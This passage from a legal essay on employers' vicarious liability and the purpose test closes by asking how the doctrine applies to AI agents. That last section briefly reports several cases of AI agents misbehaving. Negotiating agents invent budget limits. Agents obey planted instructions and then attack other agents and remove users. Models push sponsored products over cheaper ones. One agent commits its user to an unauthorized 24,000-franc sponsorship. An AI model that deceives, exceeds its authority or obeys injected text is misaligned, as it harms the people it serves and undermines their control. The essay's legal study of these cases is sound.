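Geistfeld's most theoretical objection is that employers' control over their employees, which is supposed to help justify making employers pay, cannot alone explain why they should pay for an employee's speeding but not for a stabbing. Gonzalez's employer owed nothing for the stabbing, but it would probably have had to pay if he had hit the other motorist's pickup while speeding to deliver his load. The employer had authorized neither act, and it had the same power over how he did his job in both cases.

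The 1958 Restatement tried to explain this liability in Section 8A, which says an agent has an "inherent power" to make the principal liable. The power comes from the agency relationship itself and exists to protect people whom the agent harms. Geistfeld imagines an employer who orders its staff not to commit any torts while working. Obeying that order would protect the public, so it would be odd for the law to protect the public by giving employees a power to disobey it. The power helps victims only by letting them collect from the employer, and Geistfeld does not think the employer's wealth is a good enough reason to make it pay.

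He finds no better explanation in the 2006 edition. The identification rationale would provide one, but modern agency law has abandoned the fiction it rests on.

Comment b's point about what employers can effectively control does suggest a link between purpose and control. A company that pays its drivers by the delivery can expect some of them to speed, and it can change how it pays them. That change would probably not deter a driver who is acting on a personal grudge, since he is unlikely to be thinking about his pay.

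However, an employee's motive is only loosely linked to the employer's ability to prevent the harm. A clinic that requires a second member of staff at examinations might prevent abuse more effectively than a coal merchant can prevent lapses of attention through supervision. Yet under the purpose test, the merchant is liable for the lapse, while the clinic is usually not liable for the abuse.

Geistfeld would replace agency law here with ordinary tort law, which treats employer and employee as two separate people. In his view, an employer that chooses to set up a business and put employees to work in it should be liable for harm that results from the risks this foreseeably creates, even if it was not at fault. He compares the employer to the owner of a dog that is known to chase bicycles, who is liable without fault if the dog injures a cyclist by chasing him, but not if it uncharacteristically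 bites someone standing on a lawn.

Any employer can foresee that people trying to do their jobs will sometimes be careless or overzealous, so Geistfeld would still hold employers liable for acts meant to serve them. For personal wrongs, he would ask whether the job raised the foreseeable risk above the background risk that the employee would have done such a thing anyway, and then whether the injury came from that added risk or was a coincidence. His example of a coincidence is an 1899 Pennsylvania case in which a tree fell on a speeding railcar. The car would not have been under the tree if it had been going more slowly, but its speed did not make the tree more likely to fall.

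In *Burton*, the background risk is the risk that Johnson would have assaulted someone whatever his job. The clinic gave him private rooms and patients who needed, and perhaps depended on, drugs he could withhold. Geistfeld thinks that this arguably increased the risk and that the clinic could have foreseen it. The alleged threat is good evidence on the second question because it connects the abuse to Johnson's power over the medication. If he had attacked a passerby outside the building during his lunch break, the job would have contributed little beyond putting him on that street, and the clinic should owe nothing.

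Burton would therefore have a good chance of reaching a jury, though she might still lose. Geistfeld would let courts limit liability for openly stated policy reasons, and he uses health care as an example. California's courts have refused to impose liability without fault on drug manufacturers and pharmacies, partly to keep medicines available and affordable. A court could rely on the same reasons to hold medical employers liable only when the employee meant to serve them. That would restore the purpose test for clinics, but judges would have to defend it as health policy.

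Measuring the background risk is a harder problem. Geistfeld cites a figure of about 55 hours a week for the time an average American worker spends on work-related activities, so some assaults will happen at work even if work does nothing to cause them. He replies that courts already compare risks in this way in negligence cases, as when they ask whether a shop in a dangerous neighborhood exposes its customers to more crime than they would face elsewhere. Neighborhood crime figures can help answer that question, but a jury in a case like *Burton* would have to estimate how one man would have behaved in a different job, which is at least as speculative as asking what he was trying to do.

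### What liability does to incentives

Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, asked as an economist when society gains from making the employer pay. Many employees cannot pay a large judgment. If the employer isn't liable, victims bear part of the cost, and the business looks more profitable than it is and tends to grow too large. If every employee could afford to pay for the harm they did, and could easily agree with the employer on who should bear the risk, it would hardly matter which of them was liable, because employees who expected to pay would demand higher wages and the business would bear the cost anyway.

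This argument applies only to harm that the business causes. Sykes measures this by comparing the chance of the wrong while the employee has the job with the chance if the business closed and the employee stayed unemployed. A service station fully causes its attendant's negligent repairs, because he would make none without the job. If he also beats his wife, and would do so with or without the job, the station doesn't cause that at all. Some stressful jobs might make such violence more likely, and would then be a partial cause.

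In Sykes's numerical example, a person has a 0.1 chance of causing $10,000 of harm if unemployed and a 0.2 chance if employed. The job therefore adds an expected cost of $1,000 (0.1 × $10,000). The table adds a case above and a case below that one. The table assumes that the employee has no money and that the employer can do nothing to reduce the risk.

| Chance of harm without the job | Chance with the job | Expected cost the job adds | What a liable employer expects to pay |
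|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | $0 | $2,000 |

An employer who is not liable expects to pay nothing in any of these cases. Liability is therefore exactly right in the top row and exactly wrong in the bottom one. In the middle row, where hiring adds $1,000 of harm, both rules are off by $1,000. If the worker would bring in $1,500 more than the wages and other costs of hiring, society would gain from the job, but a liable employer expects to pay $2,000 and won't hire. If the worker would bring in only $500 more, the job does more harm than good, but an employer who isn't liable will hire anyway.

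Ideally, the employer would pay for only the part of the harm that the job adds. If courts must choose between full liability and none, Sykes concludes that the more the job contributes to the wrong, the more likely full liability is to be the better choice.

Liability can also reduce the harm itself. Suppose that, in the middle row, a $300 precaution would lower the chance of harm from 0.2 to 0.12, preventing $800 of expected harm. The employer would save money by taking the precaution only if it were liable for the harm.

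But liability can have the opposite effect on the employee. Employers rarely sue their employees to get the money back, so an employee who expects the victim to collect from the employer may worry less about being sued. The threat of dismissal can make up for this, but only if the employee wants to keep the job.

Sykes sets two conditions for making employers pay for wrongs that employees commit deliberately and for personal motives. The job must have caused the wrong, at least in large part, and liability must not weaken the employee's own incentives too much. He applies these conditions to a 1976 case in which a federal appeals court let a jury hold a trucking company liable for a deliveryman who raped a customer after his job got him into her home. Sykes considers the result efficient if the job made the rape considerably more likely.

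When the job did not cause the wrong but the employer could have prevented it, Sykes prefers to hold employers liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. This is close to the existing claim for negligent supervision. Chamallas cites Gary Schwartz's argument that such claims are often hard to win because the victim has to identify what the employer should have done. Vicarious liability does not require the victim to show this.

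Sykes's analysis partly supports the purpose test. He finds that when an employee commits a wrong while trying to serve the employer, there is rarely any doubt that the job caused it. Liability for those wrongs is usually efficient, and Geistfeld also supports it. Both object to making purpose a requirement, because that excludes wrongs committed for personal reasons, even when the job made them much more likely.

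The main weakness of Sykes's approach is that no court will know whether the chance was 0.1 or 0.2. He conceded that it may be impossible to identify the better rule case by case, and suggested choosing a rule for each general class of cases. Chamallas's proposal and the draft Section 5A would do this for sexual assault. A legislature or the American Law Institute could study how often such assaults happen in clinics or prisons, but a jury can't be expected to.

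### Fairness and the search for a limit

The best-known judicial attacks on the purpose test came from California and New York. In *Carr v. William C. Crowell Co.* (1946), a construction worker threw a hammer at the plaintiff after an argument. He was plainly not trying to help his employer. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court held the employer liable anyway because the dispute arose out of the employment, remarking that people do not leave their personal qualities behind when they go to work.

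In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman returning from shore leave turned wheels on the wall of a floating drydock, which flooded the drydock and partly sank his ship. Judge Friendly of the Second Circuit wrote that the motive test did not realistically account for the risks of operating a ship. He held the government liable because a business cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities.

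The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) takes a different view of what is fair. An employer can expect mishaps in the course of the work, but comment b warns against confusing these with the possibility that a job may give someone an occasion for deliberate misconduct distinct from the work. A delivery company wants deliveries and profits from them, so it is fair to hold it liable when they go wrong. That reasoning doesn't extend to a driver's act of revenge, which the company neither wants nor profits from.

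Geistfeld answers that an employer who has paid for a purely personal wrong can recover the money from the employee. That is legally correct, but employers seldom try to do so, and many employees could not pay. The employer would usually bear the loss in practice, so the question of fairness remains.

Judges have worried more about where liability would end. Schwartz pointed out that cuts are characteristic of selling knives and side effects are characteristic of making drugs, yet sellers and manufacturers do not automatically pay for them. If a business should bear every loss that is typical of it, there is no obvious reason to require that an employee did anything wrong. Geistfeld accepts this criticism of Traynor and, to a lesser extent, of Friendly. He thinks his own test avoids it because it covers only employees' torts that result from a risk the job added. This limits liability in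 principle, but its usefulness depends on whether juries can estimate the background risk.

Few American courts have followed Traynor and Friendly. A 2023 draft of the Restatement of Torts, quoted by Geistfeld, lists only the Second Circuit, California and "a few other jurisdictions" as having applied such an approach. But Chamallas wrote in 2013 that many courts had abandoned the purpose test since the 1960s. The two accounts may differ partly in how they count courts that keep the test's wording but read it very loosely, as Delaware's did in the case of the police officer and the shoplifting suspect.

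Courts abroad have been more receptive to the approach. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada adopted a version of it in a case about the sexual abuse of children in residential care. Two years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on the Canadian decision.

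## Ways to hold an employer liable whatever the employee's purpose

American courts that keep the purpose test can still make an employer pay for an employee's personal wrong on other grounds. Section 219(2) of the 1958 Restatement, which the Delaware Supreme Court's *Sherman v. State of Delaware Department of Public Safety* (2018) reprints, makes an employer liable for a tort outside the scope of employment if:

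- the employer intended the conduct or its consequences;
- the employer was negligent or reckless;
- the conduct violated a duty that the employer could not delegate;
- the employee claimed to act or speak for the employer, and someone relied on the employee's apparent authority; or
- the employment relationship "aided" the employee in committing the tort.

The 2006 Restatement keeps the first four grounds in some form. It dropped the last, and courts still disagree about whether to accept it.

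### Authorized, intended and ratified acts

Suppose a landlord tells his caretaker to frighten a tenant into leaving, and the caretaker breaks her windows. If the caretaker had actual authority to do that, the landlord is liable even if the caretaker did it only because he hates her. Under Section 2.01 of the 2006 Restatement, an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants him to act that way. The tenant therefore has to prove what the landlord conveyed and that the caretaker reasonably took it to cover breaking windows. An order to frighten her might cover that, but probably not arson.

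An employer's practices can also show what it wants. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth* (1998) mentions a 1990 Alabama case in which an employer had a policy of discouraging women from seeking promotion. The trial court thought a supervisor's sexual harassment was simply a way of furthering that policy, and treated him as acting within the scope of employment. Authorized wrongs often pass the purpose test in this way, so authorization matters most when an employee follows orders for his own reasons.

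If an employer approves an act afterward (ratification), the law treats the act as if the employer had authorized it in advance. The employer must have known the important facts, and the employee must have acted, or claimed to act, on the employer's behalf. If the landlord gave no order but thanked the caretaker on hearing about the windows, the tenant would have to show that the caretaker broke them for the landlord or claimed to have done so. In *Vargas*, the restaurant fired Mosley within a week and apologized, so it would be hard to argue that it had approved of his slur.

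### Careless selection, training and supervision

Section 213 of the 1958 Restatement makes an employer liable for its own negligence or recklessness, for instance in giving unclear orders, choosing unsuitable people for risky work or supervising them badly. Section 7.05 of the 2006 edition imposes much the same liability and also requires an employer to take reasonable care toward people with whom it has a special relationship, including protecting them from its own staff.

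The injured person must prove that the employer was careless and that this caused the harm. The employee's motive is no defense, because the claim concerns the employer's own conduct. (For the same reason, this claim could be useful against the makers of AI systems.)

These cases often depend on what the employer knew. According to FindLaw's summary of *Ellerth*, an employer is negligent if it knew or should have known about sexual harassment and failed to stop it. Michigan's rule on negligent hiring is harder for plaintiffs to meet. Justice Kelly, dissenting in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Zsigo v. Hurley Medical Center* (2006), pointed out that the employer must have known of the employee's criminal tendencies.

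The evidence in the Iowa Supreme Court's *Martin v. Tovar* (2023) illustrates how hard it is to prove an employer's knowledge. At about 2 a.m., police in Muscatine arrested a driver for drunk driving. Officer Thomas Tovar gave the driver's drunk passenger, Shari Martin, a courtesy ride to her hotel, followed her to her room and raped her. All of Martin's claims against the city were for vicarious liability, but she tried to show that the city could have foreseen the assault. Tovar had poor evaluations, the department had demoted him from detective for misconduct, and his girlfriend had made a domestic abuse complaint that she later dropped. Martin's boyfriend swore that he had overheard a lieutenant say other officers knew of earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. Another woman alleged that Tovar had assaulted her in the police station years before, but she had told only her own boyfriend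 until Martin sued.

The court concluded that Tovar was a substandard officer but that nothing the city knew suggested he would rape someone. A negligence claim would have relied on much the same evidence and might well have failed too, although the lieutenant's alleged remark could have troubled a jury.

Public employers may also have immunity. The Delaware Supreme Court (2016) upheld a judgment for the city of Wilmington and its police chief after a drunk, off-duty officer ran a red light in his own car and hit Morgan McCaffrey. Lexplug's *McCaffrey v. City of Wilmington* reports that a state statute protected the city's decisions about hiring, retaining and supervising the officer.

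Some legislatures see less need for a negligent-hiring claim when the employer is already vicariously liable. Under the Iowa Legislature's *No liability for negligent hiring in actions involving commercial motor vehicles*, an employer that meets certain conditions is not liable for negligent hiring if its driver was acting within the scope of employment.

### Duties that an employer cannot delegate

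Under Section 7.06 of the 2006 Restatement, a principal whom the law requires to protect someone "cannot avoid liability by delegating performance of the duty". Carriers such as railways and bus companies are the traditional example. If a bus conductor punches a passenger over a private grudge, the company is liable because it owed the passenger a safe journey. The passenger must prove that the company owed this duty and that its employee violated it, but need not prove that the company was careless. The rule doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the conductor leans out and punches, because the company owes pedestrians no such duty.

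In *Sherman*, Delaware applied the idea to people under arrest. In 2009, a state police officer arrested a woman, whom the court called Jane Doe, for shoplifting. She also had an outstanding warrant. She said he threatened her with a weekend in jail unless she performed oral sex on him. He denied any sexual contact until investigators found DNA evidence on her jacket, then claimed she had started it. Both later died. Doe's claim against the officer's estate came too late, so the State was the only remaining source of compensation.

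This was the same case in which Delaware's highest court had read the purpose test so generously in 2013. The court had sent the question of purpose to a jury, which found for the State. In 2018 Chief Justice Strine, writing for the majority, admitted that sending the question to a jury had been a mistake. Doe had never argued that the officer wanted sex partly for the State's benefit. The majority now required a purpose to serve the employer in the wrongful act itself, not just in the arrest. McLeese later took much the same view in his partial dissent in *Trump v. Carroll*.

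Doe therefore could not win under Section 228, but the majority held the State liable anyway. One of its two reasons was a non-delegable duty. Delaware makes even peaceful resistance to arrest a crime, so an arrested person cannot lawfully escape an officer who abuses her. The majority reasoned that a state that takes away people's liberty is responsible for their safety in its officers' custody.

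For support, it cited an Indiana appeals court's ruling about an officer who raped a handcuffed and extremely drunk woman. Indiana's Supreme Court later analyzed that case as a question of scope of employment, asking whether the officer's job naturally or predictably led to the abuse of authority. The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for Delaware's approach, but the argument about arrest does not depend on it. That argument would be harder to apply to Martin, who was not under arrest when Tovar drove her to the hotel.

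### Apparent authority

Under Section 2.03 of the 2006 Restatement, a person has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the person may act for the principal, and the belief can be traced to something the principal conveyed. Under Section 7.08, the principal is liable if an agent uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a tort while dealing with an outsider on the principal's behalf or claiming to do so.

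The standard example, which the Michigan Supreme Court takes from the 1958 commentary, is a store manager who cheats customers. The owner made him manager, so customers reasonably believe that he speaks for the store when he quotes a price or describes the goods. The owner is liable even if the manager keeps all the money and means to harm the owner, because the customers had no way to know his motive and were entitled to trust his position.

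Courts use a related idea to hold hospitals liable for doctors who are not their employees but whom patients reasonably take to be their agents. The State Bar of Michigan's *Markel v. William Beaumont Hosp* (2025) reports that Michigan's highest court revived a malpractice claim against a hospital on this basis in July 2025. According to Law360's *Mich. Justices Nix Ruling On ER Doctor-Hospital Agency*, the patient did not have to prove reliance. That goes further than the 1958 Restatement, which requires reliance on apparent authority.

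Apparent authority works well as a basis for liability for lies and fraud but seldom for assaults, as the Reporter's Notes to the 2006 Restatement recognize. Hardly anyone would think that a trucking company had authorized its driver to stab a motorist. Doe testified that she knew the officer was breaking the law when he demanded sex, and the State used this against her. But she could fear him without believing that the State approved of the demand, because he could influence whether she went to jail.

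### Employment that "aided" the wrong

The disputed "aided" ground covers facts such as Doe's fear of the officer's real power. Its best-known uses are in two 1998 U.S. Supreme Court decisions about harassment by supervisors. In one, Kimberly Ellerth, a salesperson for Burlington Industries, alleged that Ted Slowik, a manager above her immediate supervisor, made repeated sexual remarks and told her he could make her life at the company "very hard or very easy". He never carried out his threats, and she received a promotion. She knew that Burlington had a policy against harassment but told nobody in authority about his conduct.

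The trial court found that Burlington neither knew nor should have known about Slowik's conduct, so Ellerth could not win by proving negligence. The purpose test was unlikely to help her either, because the U.S. Supreme Court stated as a general rule that a supervisor's sexual harassment is outside the scope of employment.

It nevertheless drew on the "aided" rule to allow vicarious liability under Title VII, a federal employment discrimination statute. *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth* (Werner, 1999) explains that the employer is liable for a hostile environment created by a supervisor unless it proves both that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the harassed employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. Fault still matters under this rule, but the employer has to prove that it was careful.

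The companion case involved Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard in Boca Raton, Florida. She never complained to the city about harassment by two supervisors, Terry and Silverman. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Finds Employers Liable for Sexual Harassment for Supervisors* recounts that another former lifeguard did, and that the city reprimanded the men and made them choose between an unpaid suspension and losing leave. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lower court was wrong to reject liability under Section 219(2)(d). The Court also rejected the argument that "aided" covers only apparent authority, reasoning that the word would then add almost nothing to the section.

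Because both decisions interpreted Title VII, state courts remained free to reject the "aided" rule for ordinary torts. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted it in *Sherman* as its second reason for holding the State liable. The officer's power to arrest Doe and threaten her with jail had helped him commit the wrong, and the majority noted that plumbers and accountants have no comparable power over their customers.

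In *Zsigo*, the Michigan Supreme Court had refused to adopt the rule. Police took Marian Zsigo to a hospital emergency room in 1998 during a manic depressive episode, and staff put her in restraints. She begged a nursing assistant who was cleaning the room to release her, and made sexual remarks to him. She said she had at first wanted to drive him out, but then came to think he was powerful and would free her. He engaged in sexual acts with her and left her tied up. A jury awarded her $1.25 million. The appeals court threw out the award, and the Supreme Court agreed that the hospital was not liable.

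The majority found it hard to imagine an employee's tort that employment had not aided, and feared that the exception would make employers strictly liable. The Iowa Supreme Court agreed in *Martin*, borrowing a federal judge's example of a barista who poisons a customer's coffee. Because only the job made the poisoning possible, the coffee shop might be liable for the murder under the exception. The court also relied on a state statute that limits cities' liability to torts within the scope of employment or duties.

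The objection about strict liability is weak on its own because respondeat superior already imposes liability without fault, as Strine pointed out with the example of a delivery driver's minor collision. A better objection, which the barista illustrates, is that "aided" could cover almost anything. Kelly answered it by requiring that the employee misuse authority the employer had granted, not merely take advantage of an opportunity. She cited a Vermont decision about an on-duty deputy sheriff who sexually assaulted a store cashier. The court considered the opportunity that the job created, the victim's powerlessness and the employer's chance to prevent the wrong.

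A rule based on power over the victim would probably excuse the coffee shop, since a barista cannot make anyone drink. It would be harder to apply to Zsigo's case, because the hospital had tied her down and given the assistant access to her room, but he may have had no authority to release her. Vermont's dissenters also worried that the rule would cover teachers, nurses and therapists. That would greatly expand employers' liability, though Chamallas and others want employers to be liable for abuses by such employees.

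### Why the 2006 Restatement dropped it

The drafters thought that apparent authority and the employer's duty of reasonable care would cover the cases that "aided" was probably meant to cover. DeMott, their Reporter, also considered the old wording too general, since it allowed liability solely because the agency relationship had helped the agent commit the tort. The American Law Institute has since added a note to the 1958 edition saying that its members never approved the "aided" theory. Geistfeld reports that most courts reject it. His risk-based test would address the same abuses through tort law.

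Doe's case shows a gap in the drafters' explanation. She did not believe the officer was acting with authority, and she conceded that she had no evidence that this particular officer posed a risk. The State could also have pointed to its precautions, such as a rule that officers call in their mileage when driving a person of the opposite sex. Claims based on apparent authority and on a lack of reasonable care might therefore both have failed. She could still have relied on the non-delegable duty, which the 2006 Restatement keeps, but only in a court that extends it to people under arrest.

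DeMott has acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote. She allows that vicarious liability may be justifiable if an employer gives an agent power over important parts of a vulnerable person's life, and the victim could not reasonably have thought the agent was authorized. She cites a 2009 case about an assisted-living home.

### What the injured person has to prove instead

Under the purpose test, an injured person need not prove that the employer did anything wrong or knew of any wrongdoing. To recover for a personal wrong, however, the victim usually needs evidence of what the employer ordered or approved, what it led customers to believe, or what it knew or should have known about the employee. Much of that evidence is likely to be in the employer's files. The victim need not prove fault if the employer owed them a non-delegable duty, but employers owe such duties only to certain people.

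For example, if a clinic's employee threatens and abuses a patient, as Burton alleged, the patient might have to show that the clinic had received earlier complaints or neglected an ordinary precaution. If she were the first to complain and the precautions were reasonable, a negligence claim would probably fail. Kelly objected in *Zsigo* that such a victim bears the whole loss, although only the employer could have limited the employee's power over her.

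## Whether an AI agent can have a purpose in the sense of the test

Suppose the coal merchant hands his sales work to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out the steps toward a goal with little supervision. He asks it to win back customers who have left for a rival, and it falsely claims online that the rival sells wet coal. If a human salesman had posted the claim, a court applying the purpose test would ask whether he meant to serve the merchant, and he plainly did. A court today would probably never reach that question if an AI agent posted it.

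### The law as it stands

Respondeat superior requires an employee, and an employee is a kind of agent. In common-law agency, only a person can be an agent, meaning someone or something, such as a corporation, that can hold legal rights and owe obligations. *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (DeMott, around 2006) explains that a computer program is not a person in this sense, so the law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or fax machine. The commentary on Section 1.04 of the 2006 Restatement takes the same position, though it describes programs only as they are "at present". Statutes on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent", but the official commentary to the main one calls such a program a machine and a tool.

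DeMott also argued that a malfunctioning program does not resemble an employee on a frolic. If the program does something that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty device.

The merchant therefore can't defend himself by arguing that the program was acting for its own purposes. But the rival can't rely on section 2.04 of the 2006 Restatement, which makes employers liable for "torts committed by employees", because a program is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach. The rival would have to show that the merchant used the program carelessly or that its developer sold a defective product. The rival could win against a human salesman's employer without proving either.

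Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, worried that if a machine causes unforeseeable harm through something it has learned, there may be no careless human to sue. He would make the people or companies that deploy such machines vicariously liable and classify the machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood". Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, had already drawn an analogy between AI liability and respondeat superior.

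According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defense in itself. In California, the merchant therefore couldn't answer the rival simply by pointing out that the program had acted on its own. The rival would still need a valid claim, and Yao notes that the statute does not settle how to divide responsibility between users and developers.

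The American Law Institute is working on the wider question. Its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the project to October 2024. Geistfeld, the critic of the purpose test, is one of the project's two Reporters. The other participants include DeMott, Judge Blackburne-Rigsby, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Institute chose to write principles instead of a Restatement because, as Geistfeld put it in the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, there were too few decided cases to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would not help the coal merchant's rival, who complains of defamation. The Institute scheduled a meeting of the project's advisers for June 2026 but has not yet adopted a text.

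### If an AI has no purposes at all

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. Many legal rules depend on intent, so a company might escape them by using a program instead of a person. Ayres and Balkin propose that where the law requires intent, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its acts. Otherwise, they propose that courts hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care.

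They argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect their freedom, and that programs have no such freedom to protect. For example, someone who defames a public figure is liable only if they knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was, because a stricter rule would make people afraid to speak.

This argument fits the purpose test less well than it fits defamation. The purpose test limits what the employer must pay for, and an employer might want that limit whether its worker is a person or a program. The test has never protected the employee, who is liable whatever the motive. Another of their principles, that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI, is more useful here.

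The two Restatements would violate that principle to very different degrees if a court treated an AI as an employee but found that it had no purposes. Under Section 228 of the 1958 Restatement, which always requires a purpose to serve the employer, the merchant would never be vicariously liable for the program, even for an ordinary careless delivery. Section 7.07 of the 2006 Restatement could still work, because the result would depend on whether the program's conduct was independent of its work, which a court could decide from outward facts.

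A court could still apply Section 228 to a program by judging purpose objectively, asking whether a reasonable observer would see the act as the merchant's business. The D.C. judges rejected that approach for human employees in *Trump v. Carroll*. The presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose would not be enough by itself, because it would establish only that the program intended the rival to lose customers. A salesman with a private grudge against the rival would intend that too. The court would also have to presume that a program acts on behalf of whoever set it to work.

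### Purpose as a pattern of behavior

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think such presumptions are less novel than they seem. In their view, intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts have always constructed it from outward evidence. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which the court held a man to the sale of his farm, though he claimed he had been joking when he agreed to it, because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Corporations have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay argue that courts can likewise treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person or deciding whether it is conscious.

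Two experiments tested whether AI agents behave in ways from which courts infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a small server program with a login system while the test environment produced four kinds of failure, namely missing software, blocked files, conflicting network ports and corrupted settings. The order and severity of the failures varied at random across fifty trials. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were active, apparently because small fixes were hopeless and it had to try a new approach, such as another programming language.

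This is decent evidence of persistence. (Fifty trials can't rule out occasional drift. An agent that changed goals 6 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of never doing so in fifty trials, since 0.94^50 ≈ 0.05.) But nothing in the task gave the agent a reason to pursue any other goal. Similarly, an employer who sees an employee keep trying to fix a server still doesn't know what the employee would do if he met an old enemy at work.

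The second experiment is closer to the facts of a lawsuit. In each of one hundred sessions, two AI agents negotiated a software license. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down, preserve flexibility and obtain the source code, while the seller's agent was to maximize revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every session ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents devised contract terms that nobody had suggested. They also made things up, including budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

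A human buyer who invented a budget limit to get a lower price would easily pass the purpose test, since the lie was meant to benefit the employer. The AI agents' lies could be explained the same way, but the models could also have been imitating the many examples of bluffing negotiators in their training text. To tell these explanations apart, one could repeat the sessions with a buyer's agent that had no reason to seek a lower price and see whether it still invented a budget.

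Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their experiments took place in controlled settings and cover only some aspects of autonomy. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed and ran the experiments with little human direction.

They would apply Section 7.07(2) to AI agents by treating the system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its agent) as a job description. A broad instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" would bring a wide range of conduct within the scope of employment, including the invented budgets. This seems right but incomplete. They also list five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional: how much initiative it takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. Only persistence has much to do with what the AI was trying to achieve, so an agent could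 score highly on all five while working against the company that deployed it.

### Whether an AI can go on a frolic

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that respondeat superior can work for AI agents. Courts decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment partly by looking for human failings, such as drunkenness, fatigue or personal motives. AI agents don't have these, so the test can't separate their acts within the scope from those outside it.

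One could accept all of that and still apply the doctrine. If an AI never acts for personal reasons, the exclusion for personal acts would hardly ever apply, so the employer would be liable for nearly every tort the agent committed in its work. That rule is workable, though some people would find it too strict.

Their other objection, that it is unclear who an AI agent's employer is, is harder to answer. A human employee usually has one employer, but several companies may shape an AI agent's conduct: one trains the model, another runs it, and a third builds the application, while the user gives it tasks. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A shopping agent that does this is serving the company behind the promotion at its user's expense. A purpose test might be useful in such a case, because asking whom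 the recommendation served could help identify the company that should pay for it. The 1958 Restatement already allows that one act can serve two employers.

Outsiders can also take over an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that followed hostile instructions in a document outsiders could edit, and then attacked other agents and removed users. A clerk who obeys a forged memo from head office still means to serve the company. By the same reasoning, if the agents mistook the planted text for their owner's orders, their acts would fall within the scope of employment, even though the acts did not serve the owner and so look like a frolic.

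Yao thinks that an AI can go on a frolic, and that the user should not be liable when it does. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases in which an agent changes its own subgoals or takes steps that nobody has checked. The developer would instead be strictly liable, for selling a product that could depart from its user's plan without first checking with the user. The main example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm. That example hardly needs the doctrine of frolic, though, because the user is the victim and nobody is trying to hold the user liable.

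Yao's analogy conflicts with DeMott's account of the law, but that objection is not decisive because Yao is proposing how courts should decide cases. A more serious objection is that a frolic is different from a mistake. A driver who takes a wrong turn and ends up ten miles off his route is still trying to deliver the coal. An agent that takes an unchecked step because it has misunderstood its task is much more like the lost driver than like one who has gone to the beach.

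Yao's rule for sorting cases is narrower than the definition of drift and largely avoids this problem. A court would check the agent's logs for an overall goal set by a human and a chain of subgoals or actions connecting that goal to the harmful step. It would also ask whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation. The step counts as a frolic only if no such chain exists or the agent has adopted a new final aim, so an unauthorized way of reaching the assigned goal is not a frolic.

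For example, in March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a man had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had not authorized the sponsorship, but it was a way to get him into Davos, so it was not a frolic under Yao's rule. The Restatements treat an employee's disobedience similarly.

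Under the Restatements, an employer is liable when an employee uses forbidden means to do the job. Yao instead compares the AI to an independent contractor, because the user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the method, and would often hold the developer liable. But the power to control how the work gets done is enough to make someone an employer, even if they don't use it, and many users have much of that power over an AI agent. They can forbid certain steps, require approval for others, or stop the agent partway through. A business that could do all this and chose not to looks more like an inattentive employer than a contractor's client. Cheong and colleagues would reply that no user can inspect or change the model's training or its safety filters. That is true, but an employer can't inspect or change the workings of an employee's brain either.

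### Evidence of what an AI was trying to do

A court applying the purpose test to an AI agent would naturally start with the agent's instructions as evidence. They show what the user wanted and which tasks were assigned work under Section 7.07. They are weaker evidence of what the agent was doing because, as Cheong and colleagues report, AI agents often miss instructions, especially when there are many. Companies may also write instructions with lawsuits in mind. A company can easily add "never defame anyone" to a system prompt, and a court should be at least as cautious about that line as about a restaurant's anti-discrimination policy.

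Logs of the agent's actions are better evidence. They can record what it read, which tools it used and in what order. If the merchant's agent posted the story about wet coal and immediately sent the link to his former customers, it would be hard to deny that the story was part of the sales campaign. But the company being sued often controls the logs. Yao proposes letting courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence against that company, or make it prove its case.

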